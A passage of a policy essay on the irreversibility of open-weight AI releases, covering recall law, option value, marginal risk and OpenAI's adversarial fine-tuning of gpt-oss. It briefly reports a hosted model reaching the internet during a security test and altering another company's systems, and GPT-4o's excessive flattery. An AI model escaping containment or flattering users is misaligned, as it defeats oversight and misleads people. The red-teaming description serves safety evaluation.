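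The formula can show the size of the benefit. Suppose a developer publishes a new open-weight model every year for three years. Each would have the same fault and do 36 units of harm, for a total of 108. If the developer finds the fault two months after the first release and keeps it out of the other two models, the total falls to 36. If it takes 14 months, the second model is already public and the total is 72. Monitoring is therefore still valuable when nobody can correct the copies, but all of the benefit comes from the later releases, because the first model does 36 units of harm in every case.

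Pesticides followed a similar pattern. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, found that trial and error had worked better for pesticides in the United States than they expected. Farmers had used compounds of lead and arsenic, and later DDT. As evidence of damage built up, these gave way to safer chemicals that broke down much faster. But the change could not remove the old pesticides from the ground. When the book came out, some rice-growing soils in the Mississippi Valley still contained enough arsenic from earlier spraying to damage the crop.

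Learning across releases is therefore a good answer to the claim that the cycle is pointless for open-weight models, but not to the argument about harm from a release that has already happened. Learning is also slow when evidence takes a long time to emerge. Persuasive evidence against DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and an AI developer facing a similar delay would release many more models before learning anything.

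### Planning before release

Another reply is that the argument leaves out planning, which comes before action in the cycle. Under ISO/IEC 42001, planning includes assessing and treating risks. If a developer decides at this stage that a model is too dangerous to publish, the cycle has prevented the harm without correction.

This reply challenges the assumption that the cycle protects people mainly through correction, and it is probably the best reply. Morone and Woodhouse give it some historical support. They asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, and identified five strategies that seemed to have helped. Learning from error was only one. The others were protecting against the worst outcomes, erring on the side of caution, testing in advance and deciding which risks to deal with first.

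But planning has to be much better if correction is impossible. Planning reduces the chance that a release contains a serious missed fault, and correction reduces the harm from one. In the example with the formula, a missed fault does 2 units of harm if the developer can correct every copy and 36 if it can correct none. If the correctable model has an 18% chance of such a fault, the expected harm is 0.18 × 2 = 0.36. For the uncorrectable model to be equally safe, its chance of one must be 1%, because 0.01 × 36 is also 0.36.

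Under these assumptions, a developer that used the same checks for both kinds of release would accept 18 times as much expected harm from the one it could not correct. ISO/IEC 42001 allows this because each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. So the planning stage can protect people from an irreversible release only if the developer makes that stage stricter to compensate for the missing correction.

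### Minor faults

Many faults are too minor for the argument to matter. If a translation model handles Welsh idioms badly, its developer can improve the next version and leave the old one uncorrected. In the formula, *h* is so small that the total harm over three years is still small.

This reduces the number of releases the argument covers but does not answer it for the rest. It also assumes that the developer knows which of its models have only minor faults. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and did not proactively announce it. It later listed as a lesson that there is no such thing as a small launch.

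### Repairs by users

People who hold an open-weight model can repair it themselves, which they cannot do with a hosted model. Buytaert argues that open weights spread control among several organisations instead of ending it. A company that builds a product on an open-weight model decides which data the model can reach and which of its actions need a person's approval. The company may therefore be able to make a faulty model safe for its own customers without waiting for the developer.

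Supporters of open-source software often say that openness makes software more secure because many people can look for faults. In the formula, more reviewers reduce *D*, the time until someone detects the fault. But detecting it a month earlier saves only c × h, so the benefit depends on whether people then repair the fault. Zingg and colleagues similarly think that openness could help defenders, but that the lack of cheap and reliable ways to repair language models currently limits how much it helps.

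As with a recall, whether people make the repair depends largely on whom the fault harms. Zingg and colleagues note that a security flaw in ordinary software usually harms whoever runs it, so each user who installs the repair leaves attackers with one fewer target. But if a model helps an attacker make a weapon, the victims may never have used the model, and responsible users who install the repair do not make them any safer.

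When a fault harms the people who run the model, repairs by users are therefore a good answer to the claim that nobody can correct open weights, but they are almost no answer when the fault is useful to someone who wants to harm others.

### Old models

Finally, models go out of date. Zingg and colleagues observe that capabilities keep rising, so a country that relies on older published models will fall behind. If most people abandon a faulty model after eight months instead of 36, it does 8 units of harm in the example even if nobody corrects any copies. That is still four times the harm done when the developer corrects every copy after two months, but the difference is much smaller than when people keep using the model for 36 months.

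This reply works well for faults that do harm through ordinary use, because ordinary users tend to move to better models. It works less well for deliberate misuse, because a criminal needs only a model that is good enough for the crime. Suppose a developer publishes a model that gives useful help with making a nerve agent, discovers this and makes sure that its later models cannot. Other developers do the same. The later models are better at nearly everything else, but the old one is now the best available for making a nerve agent, so the correction has given anyone planning such an attack a reason to keep it.

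## What can be done once weights are public

A developer that finds a serious fault in published weights cannot repair or retrieve every copy, but others can still limit the damage. Governments can order the developer to stop supplying the model, websites and hosting companies can remove it, and people at risk from it can protect themselves. The EU has gone furthest in making some of these measures legal duties.

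### Recall and withdrawal in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a recruitment tool, and for the general-purpose models inside them. It defines recall and withdrawal only for systems. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a withdrawal is any measure intended to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, and a recall is any measure intended to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions depend on a measure's purpose, so a provider that tried to recall 10,000 copies and got back 300 would still have carried out a recall.

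The definition of recall covers only systems that deployers have received, and the Act does not count people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. A recall under this definition would therefore not have to include copies on hobbyists' laptops.

Three articles set out who must act:

| Provision | Applies to | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | High-risk AI systems | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in products that other EU safety laws cover |
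| Article 72 | High-risk AI systems | The provider must monitor the system after sale | In practice, the same dates |
| Article 93 | General-purpose AI models | The Commission may ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 2 August 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 20* text requires a provider to act immediately once it has reason to think a system does not conform, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system also presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and tell the authorities.

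Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, so the duty does not depend on the provider running the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. The July 2026 amendment to the Act did not change Article 72's starting date, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and without those rules the duty applies to few systems.

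The amendment, which is on EUR-Lex, also exempts systems from these duties if they are on the market before the rules on high-risk systems start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells a recruitment tool in 2026 and never redesigns it may therefore never come under Article 20. Systems intended for public authorities are not exempt, but have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

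Another rule could help developers find users. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the supplier of its model, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If companies follow this rule, the developer of an open-weight model will know which businesses have built high-risk systems on it in Europe and can warn them directly. It is hard to see how this would work for a popular model, though, because a company can download the weights without contacting the developer.

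National authorities also have powers over systems. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that if a company does not take adequate corrective action in time, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include a recall. The authority can also demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

The main power over models themselves is in Article 93. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". It can discuss the problem with the provider first, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding. A provider that refuses a request may be fined. The law firm WSGR gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

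The European Commission is unlikely to start with a recall. Its guidance describes technical discussions with developers as the preferred first step, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

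The Act does not define the recall of a model, so it is unclear what a developer would have to do about weights that people have already downloaded. Suppose the Commission's AI Office finds that a general-purpose model published by a French company gives serious help with making nerve agents, and the Commission asks the company to recall it. The company deletes its download page, asks Hugging Face to remove re-uploaded and fine-tuned versions, asks hosting companies to stop running the model, writes to the customers it knows, and publishes a notice asking everyone else to delete their copies.

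If a court applied the definition of recall for AI systems, these steps would probably be enough, since each aims to take the model out of use. The Commission might reply that a recall has to achieve more than that, but it would struggle to defend fining a company for not doing something impossible. The company could therefore comply fully while thousands of copies remained. The powers are only four months old, and a court may read them differently.

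### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

Developers of the most capable models can use a voluntary code of practice to show they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

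A company that signs the Code promises to release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". One of the Code's examples of a restriction is changing the licence, which would do little about open weights that people already hold under the old terms.

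Several of the Code's monitoring methods suit open weights fairly well. A developer can search code repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use its model, pay for reports of faults and support outside research. If it also sells a service based on the model, it must monitor that service, which may reveal faults that the downloaded copies share. Özcan and colleagues observe that the Code recognises that misuse is hard to monitor after release and encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and user warnings.

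The duty to monitor may end too early. Under the Code's glossary, monitoring lasts until "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". That makes sense for a hosted model, which nobody can use once its provider retires it. But a developer that takes down a download page has arguably retired its model too, even though people continue to use their copies. The model could also be considered on the market for as long as hosting companies sell access to it, but the Code does not settle the point. A developer that withdraws a model because it is too dangerous to supply might therefore have no duty to keep monitoring it.

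The Code has a similar gap for serious incidents. A developer must investigate an incident and report it to the AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The incident can count as resolved while the copies of the model that caused it are still in use, because the developer only has to have taken measures to put the harm right, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related risks.

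Publishing one model can also weaken the protection of others. Companies that sign the Code must guard a model's weights against theft until they publish or delete them, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is reasonable if a thief could download something better for free. However, the exemption doesn't explain how to treat a model that is weaker overall but stronger at one dangerous task.

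The European Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code. The main exceptions are Meta, which declined to sign when the Code came out, and Chinese companies, none of which were on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Companies that supply models in the EU have to meet the Act's requirements even if they don't sign, but they can show compliance in another way.

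### American and Chinese rules

The US government set up a voluntary review of new AI models in 2026 but has not published its framework. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by the chip company Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association.

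MacCarthy describes how Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model from Meta, reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version. If the exclusion is as MacCarthy describes, the review would cover Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta could withdraw, but exclude the next version, even though Meta could not withdraw it once the weights were public.

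MacCarthy wants the government to review open-weight models as well, and to ban those that fail. A common objection, which he quotes from the reporter Tony Peng, is that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that criminals would still need a website such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and that American law can reach both. He also compares a ban with laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

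This answer is only partly convincing. People can share weights through BitTorrent without any company's help, and many models run on machines that criminals could own. But a ban would make a dangerous model harder to find and keep it out of ordinary products. It might also stop an impulsive or unskilled person, who may be the kind of attacker a helpful model assists most. It would do much less to stop a determined group. MacCarthy also concedes that American law cannot easily reach foreign companies and computers, and he proposes cooperation with China to deal with this.

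Export controls face the same difficulty. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. American export rules have long exempted most software and technology that is already public, and requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would achieve little. Controls are more likely to work on activities that depend on a few identifiable companies, such as selling advanced chips, renting out large computers or publishing a model. The June 2026 order against Anthropic worked quickly because one company controlled all access to Fable 5.

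Requiring a license to publish weights might also conflict with the US Constitution's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech either way.

China proposed export controls on AI on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover 23 technologies, including some that involve models. The controls would apply to deploying a restricted model abroad but not to giving foreigners access through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports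 of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption reflects the fact that the government cannot control what foreigners have already downloaded. The draft would give the government no power over DeepSeek's R1, for example, which has been public since January 2025. The licensing procedure could matter more, because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models and the government would have a chance to stop a model before its release. Preventing misuse is one of the draft's stated aims, but the draft is too new for there to be any evidence of whether officials would refuse a licence because a model was dangerous to people outside China.

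### Download sites, hosts, licences and notices

Without waiting for a government, the developer and the companies that distribute a model can take several practical steps:

| Measure | Who has to act | What it can affect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a download site | The developer or the site | New downloads from that site | Existing copies, other sites and file-sharing |
| Ending hosted access | Each hosting company | All of that company's customers | Other hosts and private machines |
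| Enforcing a licence | The developer and the courts | Businesses that the developer can identify | Anonymous users, and anyone who is keeping to the terms |
| Security notice | Users | People who see it and want to act | People who never see it or who want the fault |
| Repaired successor | Users and hosting companies | Anyone who switches | People who prefer the old version |

A developer may have very little time to withdraw a model before copies spread. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, explaining that it had accidentally missed toxicity testing, a required step in the release process. People had already downloaded the weights and put them back online. The licence for the largest version allowed this, and hosting companies were soon selling access to it. In management-standard terms, the team found a nonconformity and promptly withdrew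 the model, but the withdrawal had no effect on existing copies.

The consequences in that case seem to have been minor. The image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a more troubling example because offenders used versions of it to make sexual images of children. Its successor came out a month later, in November 2022, with sexual images filtered out of the training data, but many users stayed with the older model. The licence for version 1.5 called for users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version and reserved the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely, but the weights contained no mechanism for doing so.

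In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University recommended that websites stop distributing models that were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and lacked safety measures. Runway, which had published the weights of version 1.5, removed them from Hugging Face in August 2024 without giving a public reason. A copy soon appeared on the same site under another account. By then people had built many other image models on version 1.5, and removing the original did not affect them.

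Removing a model still makes it harder to find and stops other software from automatically downloading the faulty version. Removal works best when done early, especially if the large sites and hosts act together.

Hosting companies have more control over who can use a model when it is very large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, while a top graphics card for a home computer has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Most people who want to run such a model at a reasonable speed therefore have to use a data centre, and a few large hosts could cut off most of them. This control weakens over time because smaller models become as capable as the older large ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a single home graphics card match the best models of about a year earlier.

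Licences are most useful against established businesses. If a user breaks the terms of Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, Meta can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. A bank would probably obey, since it has lawyers and a reputation to protect. But a user who follows the terms can keep the model, however dangerous it turns out to be, unless the licence allows the developer to withdraw permission for safety reasons. A developer could include such a clause, but it would make the weights less attractive to hospitals and companies that want them because they are permanent.

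A security notice takes the fewest resources of any measure but has the most obvious drawback: it has to describe the fault clearly enough for users to see whether it affects them, which can also help an attacker. Makers of ordinary software usually prepare a repair before announcing a flaw. The developer of an open-weight model can do much the same by training a successor and telling the main hosts first, so that they can switch to it on the day of the announcement. But anyone who runs a private copy will hear about the fault at the same time as attackers do.

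Together, these five steps could protect most users from a fault such as insecure login code, but an attacker who finds a fault useful can ignore them all.

### Protecting the targets

If nobody can remove a dangerous ability from a model, people can sometimes make the ability less useful. This is often called societal defence or societal adaptation. Unlike a recall, a defence works against every copy of the model, including an attacker's, and against other models with the same ability.

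Repairing software is the clearest example. GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks because the fixes were public before they had reached users. Mozilla cannot change the copies of GLM-5.3, but it can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Once a user has installed the fix, an attack on that flaw fails whichever model wrote it. This defence is limited because many organisations install updates slowly and some machines never receive them.

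Biological defence can rely on a smaller number of companies, the firms that make DNA to order. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus or toxin from a design will usually need DNA, and these firms can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The researchers worked with the software's makers to update it, and it then caught about 97% of the rewritten versions most likely to work. They did this without changing or retrieving any of the design tools.

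The remaining 3% could still matter, and an attacker can look for a supplier that does not screen its orders. Even so, this case looks a lot like a successful plan-do-check-act cycle, because the researchers tested a defence, found a weakness, repaired it and measured the improvement.

Other harms have no such bottleneck. No software update protects a person from a fake sexual image that a stranger makes at home, but the law can still act against the people who supply and use the tools. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to suppliers if making such images is the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable result that needs no significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse.

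That last condition could be difficult for someone who distributes a complete image generator for download, since they cannot correct copies on other people's machines. They would have to rely mainly on safeguards that work from the start. The ban may apply differently to the developer of the underlying weights, because it concerns systems, and it is unclear whether fine-tuning counts as a significant modification.

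### Using the lag between hosted and open models

Defences take time to build, and the delay between hosted and open-weight models provides some of that time. A new ability usually appears first in a hosted model, whose provider can restrict it. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner called the interval before the ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and proposed that governments and companies use it to prepare.

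Suppose a fault does one unit of harm a month for 36 months, and defenders need eight months to build a defence that blocks three-quarters of it. If they start when an open-weight model with the fault is released, the total harm is 8 + 0.25 × 28 = 15 units, compared with 36 if they do nothing. If they start four months earlier, when a hosted model first shows the same ability, the total is 4 + 0.25 × 32 = 12. If they start eight months earlier, the defence is ready by the release and the total is 0.25 × 36 = 9.

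When a defence is available, each month of earlier warning reduces the harm by 0.75 units, up to the point where the defence is ready by the day of release. Monitoring can therefore reduce the harm even from a release that nobody can correct.

The current lag of three or four months is short for this purpose, though the lag of six or seven months for hacking is more useful. That is enough time to fix a list of known flaws in major software, particularly if defenders can use the hosted model to find them. It is probably not enough to replace old equipment in hospitals, and certainly not enough to pass most laws, as the EU took longer than that to postpone its rules on high-risk systems.

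The lag also seems to have shrunk. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The methods differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a plan that relied on a year's warning would now be unsafe. Whatever the average lag, an open-weight model could be the first to acquire a particular dangerous ability, and then there would be no warning.

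Preparation also requires someone to notice the new ability and tell the right people. The EU's Code could provide warning even before a hosted model comes out. A company that signs it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk it has reached so far, and must give the AI Office access to the document containing the estimate. But the experts who led the drafting of the chapter worried in 2025 that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant, and they recommended a dedicated unit.

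### Whether action by others completes the cycle

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation that finds a fault also responds to it. A hospital that repairs its software because of a fault in someone else's AI model does not fit this scheme very well. The repair comes closest to dealing with the consequences of the fault, which the standard also requires, but the hospital is doing that on the developer's behalf. It is not a correction, because the model still has the fault, or a corrective action, because the cause lies in how the developer trained or tested the model.

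Separate organisations can still complete an improvement cycle together. Software security has worked roughly this way for decades. A researcher finds a flaw and tells the maker, the maker writes a repair, the operators of a public catalogue assign the flaw a number, and users install the repair. No single company controls the process, but the participants know their roles and can see where it fails. No equally settled process exists for faults in open weights, particularly when the person who needs to act does not use the model and has never heard of its developer.

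Action by others can therefore count as the "act" step in a cycle that covers a whole industry or country. A developer should be much more reluctant to count it in its own cycle. Suppose the developer in the last example justifies its release by assuming that hospitals will have the defence in place four months later. An auditor should ask whether anyone has told the hospitals, how quickly they have installed such repairs before and what happens if they are late. If they take a year instead of four months, the harm rises from 12 units to 18.

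The developer can reduce this uncertainty by warning the hospitals early, helping to pay for the work and delaying publication until enough of them are ready. But it has little financial reason to do so, because it gains from the release while the hospitals pay for the defence and their patients are harmed if the defence fails.

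## Deciding before a release that cannot be undone

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it can still repair the model, restrict it, warn the people it might affect or decide not to publish. Publishing ends most of these options. Economists call the value of keeping such options open "option value", and they have worked out when it is large enough to justify waiting.

### Why a positive expected value is not enough

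*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied this idea to the environment, and the French economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) set out a simple version. A decision-maker can develop a piece of land now, or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent. The decision-maker doesn't yet know how much the land will be worth developed or preserved, but will know by the time of the later decision.

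Leave aside what the land earns in the first period. In the second, preserved land will be worth 50, and developed land will be worth either 100 or 20 with equal probability. Developed land is worth 60 on average, so someone who had to commit today would develop. Someone who waits can develop if the value turns out to be 100 and preserve the land if it turns out to be 20. That is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75 on average, and the extra 15 is the option value. The general rule is:

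E[max(D, P)] ≥ max(E[D], E[P])

Here *D* and *P* are the later values of developed and preserved land, and E means the average over everything that might happen. On average, choosing after learning these values is never worse than choosing before, even for someone who does not mind risk. But waiting helps only if the decision-maker learns something from it, and the OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

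Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business investment, most fully in a 1994 book. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%. The average future price is $100, so the factory's output is worth $1,100 today, and building it now brings an expected profit of $300.

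A firm that waits a year will build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a profit of $850. There is a 50% chance of this, so waiting is worth $425 next year, or $386 today. That is $86 more than building now, even though building now has a positive expected value. The usual rule of going ahead if the expected benefits exceed the costs is wrong when a decision is irreversible and can be delayed.

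Sometimes a firm should invest without waiting. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build it immediately, because the sales it would lose by waiting are worth more than the information it would gain. Pindyck adds that some firms have to invest quickly because a competitor is about to enter the market.

### Opening a model now or hosting it first

A developer faces a similar choice between publishing a model's weights immediately and hosting the model first. Consider two periods of equal length. An open model brings benefits of 10 per period, counting everyone who gains. There is a probability *p* that it is hazardous, in which case it also does 60 of harm per period. These numbers are illustrative. If the developer opens the model now, the expected value over both periods is:

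2 × 10 − *p* × 2 × 60 = 20 − 120*p*

If the developer hosts the model first, it brings only 7 in the first period, because some users need the weights. A hazardous model does the same harm as before in that period, but the developer discovers the hazard. In the second period, the developer publishes the model if it is safe and withdraws it if it is hazardous. The expected value is:

7 − 60*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 17 − 70*p*

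| Probability that the model is hazardous | Open now | Host first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.6 | 15.6 | Open now |
| 6% | 12.8 | 12.8 | Equal |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | Host first |
| 20% | −4 | 3 | Host first |
| 30% | −16 | −4 | Neither |

Hosting first gives up 3 in benefits. If the model is hazardous, it avoids a second period in which the open model would bring 10 in benefits and 60 in harm, a net loss of 50. Hosting first is therefore better when 50*p* is greater than 3, so when *p*, the probability that the model is hazardous, is above 0.06.

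At 10%, opening now has an expected value of 8, so a developer that followed the usual rule would publish, but it would do better to host first. At 20%, opening now would do more harm than good on average, but hosting first is still worthwhile because the developer can stop after one period.

Economists have used "option value" for two different quantities. In this example, at 10%, the information is worth 5 to a developer that has already decided to wait, but waiting loses 3, so the net gain is 2. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that the environmental version of option value measures the value of learning (here 5), while the business version measures the net gain from waiting (here 2). Fisher had argued that the two versions were equivalent. A developer that mistook the 5 for the net gain would overstate the case for delay.

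The example also assumes that hosting reveals every hazard. If it reveals only a share *d* of them, the developer will publish the rest in the second period, each at a net loss of 50. Hosting first is then worth only 17 − 70*p* − 50*p*(1 − *d*). At *p* = 0.1, this is at least as good as opening now only if hosting reveals at least 60% of hazards. At *p* = 0.06, it would have to reveal all of them.

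A hosted trial may not reveal a model's problems before its weights are released. OpenAI's trial of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o missed the model's excessive flattery, partly because users liked it. A trial can also end before a slow harm appears. Users of a hosted model cannot freely fine-tune its weights, so a hosted trial reveals little about what the model could do after someone removes its safeguards, and the developer has to test for that separately.

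### When a rival will publish anyway

The calculation changes if a rival is certain to publish an equally capable model, with the same hazard, by the start of the second period. Withdrawing the first developer's model would then prevent no harm, because anyone who wanted to misuse it could use the rival's. Hosting first would still lose 3 and would no longer avoid any harm, so the developer should open its model immediately, however likely the hazard is. This assumes the model would still bring benefits of 10 per period. In practice the rival's model would probably meet some of the same needs, which would reduce the loss from waiting.

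The developer can usually only guess what its rivals will do. If the probability that a rival publishes is *r*, hosting first is better when 50*p*(1 − *r*) exceeds 3. At *p* = 0.1, this requires *r* to be below 40%.

For some abilities, *r* may well be higher than that. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber capabilities. A developer that held back a leading hacking model for a year could therefore expect an equally capable one to appear before the year ended. The lag is much weaker evidence about an unusual hazard that rivals might not reproduce.

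Expectations about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two developers have equal models, each with a 20% chance of being hazardous for the same reason. Both care about all the harm, and two hazardous models do no more harm than one. If both open their models now, the total value is 40 − 24 = 16. If both host first, it is 14 − 12 + 16 = 18. Each developer does best by copying the other, so both may open their models now because each expects the other to, even though both would prefer that they both host first. A rule would solve this problem if it bound both developers, but not if it bound only one.

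### Marginal risk

Many people in the debate about open weights therefore focus on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could do without it. NTIA used this approach in its 2024 report for the US government. It counted a risk as marginal only if open weights increased it compared with closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and open models that people could already download. It applied the same test to benefits.

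Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, GitHub and several academic and civil society groups supported the approach in their comments to the agency. They mainly argued that a government should not restrict open models more tightly than equally risky alternatives. If a release adds no risk, blocking it deprives users of its benefits without protecting anyone.

In the worked example, *m*, the harm that the release adds, should then replace the harm of 60. Hosting first is better when *p*(*m* − 10) is greater than 3. At *p* = 0.1, the release would have to add more than 40 of harm per period to justify hosting first. If it added only 20, the developer should open the model now unless *p* was above 0.3.

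The most serious objection is that small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose the best open model gives an untrained attacker a 2% chance of carrying out some attack, and developers publish any model that raises this by no more than one percentage point. If ten releases each add the full point, the chance reaches 12%, although every developer could honestly report that its model had added little. A fixed limit of 5% would have stopped the fourth release.

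Open weights make this worse because they cannot be recalled. When a provider withdraws a dangerous hosted model, the baseline risk for judging later models falls again, but a published model stays in that baseline indefinitely. NTIA itself warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

Marginal risk is also hard to measure before a release. NTIA pointed out that most research examines models that are already public, which provides a baseline but little evidence about the risk a future model would add. Evidence that would justify restricting a model might therefore appear only after its release. Marginal risk is useful for deciding whether holding back one model would prevent any harm, but a developer also needs a limit on the total risk it will accept.

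### What Buhai's model shows about release timing

The worked example counts everyone's benefits and losses, but a company may care mainly about its own. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) uses option theory to explain how such a company would time its releases. In this mathematical model, the company's technical and reputational position drifts up and down at random. The company can change its position with a cheap, easily reversed patch, such as a fine-tune or a price change, or with a pivot, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse. Outsiders learn about the company's position only from the performance and safety information it publishes, and the company controls how often it publishes.

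Under Buhai's assumptions, the best strategy has two thresholds. The company waits while its position stays between them, patches when its position falls to the lower one and pivots when it rises to the upper one. It also announces a short pause in publishing information around these points. This produces quiet spells and frequent patches with an occasional major release, which resembles what AI companies do. Debt does not affect the timing of easily reversible patches, but it can distort the timing of pivots, up to a limit that depends on how much it would cost a new owner to change course.

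Buhai concludes that reversibility is valuable and proposes certifying companies' ability to roll back releases. This agrees with the older work on option value, but it is not evidence that companies release models safely. Buhai measures welfare by adding the company's value to its buyers' gains, which leaves out harm to anyone else. A company can also reverse a pivot at a cost, but it cannot reverse the publication of a model's weights. Buhai explains how to test the paper's predictions against companies' release notes and evaluations, but does not run the tests.

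The missing harm could change the decision. Suppose the developer in the worked example receives all the benefits but bears only a tenth of the harm, or 6 per period, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. It would then open the model immediately, whatever the value of *p*. It would even publish a model it knew was hazardous, because it would gain 10 per period and lose only 6.

Buhai's prediction that companies publish less just before a major release also raises a safety concern. If it is correct, outsiders will have less new information when they most need to check whether the release is wise.

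### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it

A release gate is a decision point that a model may pass only if it meets stated conditions. ISO 9001's release rules are such a gate for ordinary products. For an open-weight model, the conditions have to cover both what the model does when the developer publishes it and what it could do after other people modify it.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before publishing these models. The first, about total risk, was whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, a model counts as High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second, about marginal risk, was whether publishing the larger model would significantly advance the biological capabilities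 of open models.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) investigated these questions at OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and could spend at least $1 million on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They imitated this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and gave separate versions further training in biology and in hacking, with access to tools such as a web browser.

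The model almost completely stopped refusing, with little loss of general ability. Overall, the altered versions still scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. The extra training in hacking made little difference, mainly because the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, and the company released gpt-oss.

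Testing only the version intended for release would have been misleading. That version scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, so the score did not show what it could do once someone removed the refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open-weight releases.

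Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data were limited, their tools were fairly simple, and most of their tests were harmless substitutes for the real tasks. They did not give the competing open models the same hostile fine-tuning, but this probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. They also warn that developers must consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could gradually raise open models to a high or critical level without a clear jump in any one release.

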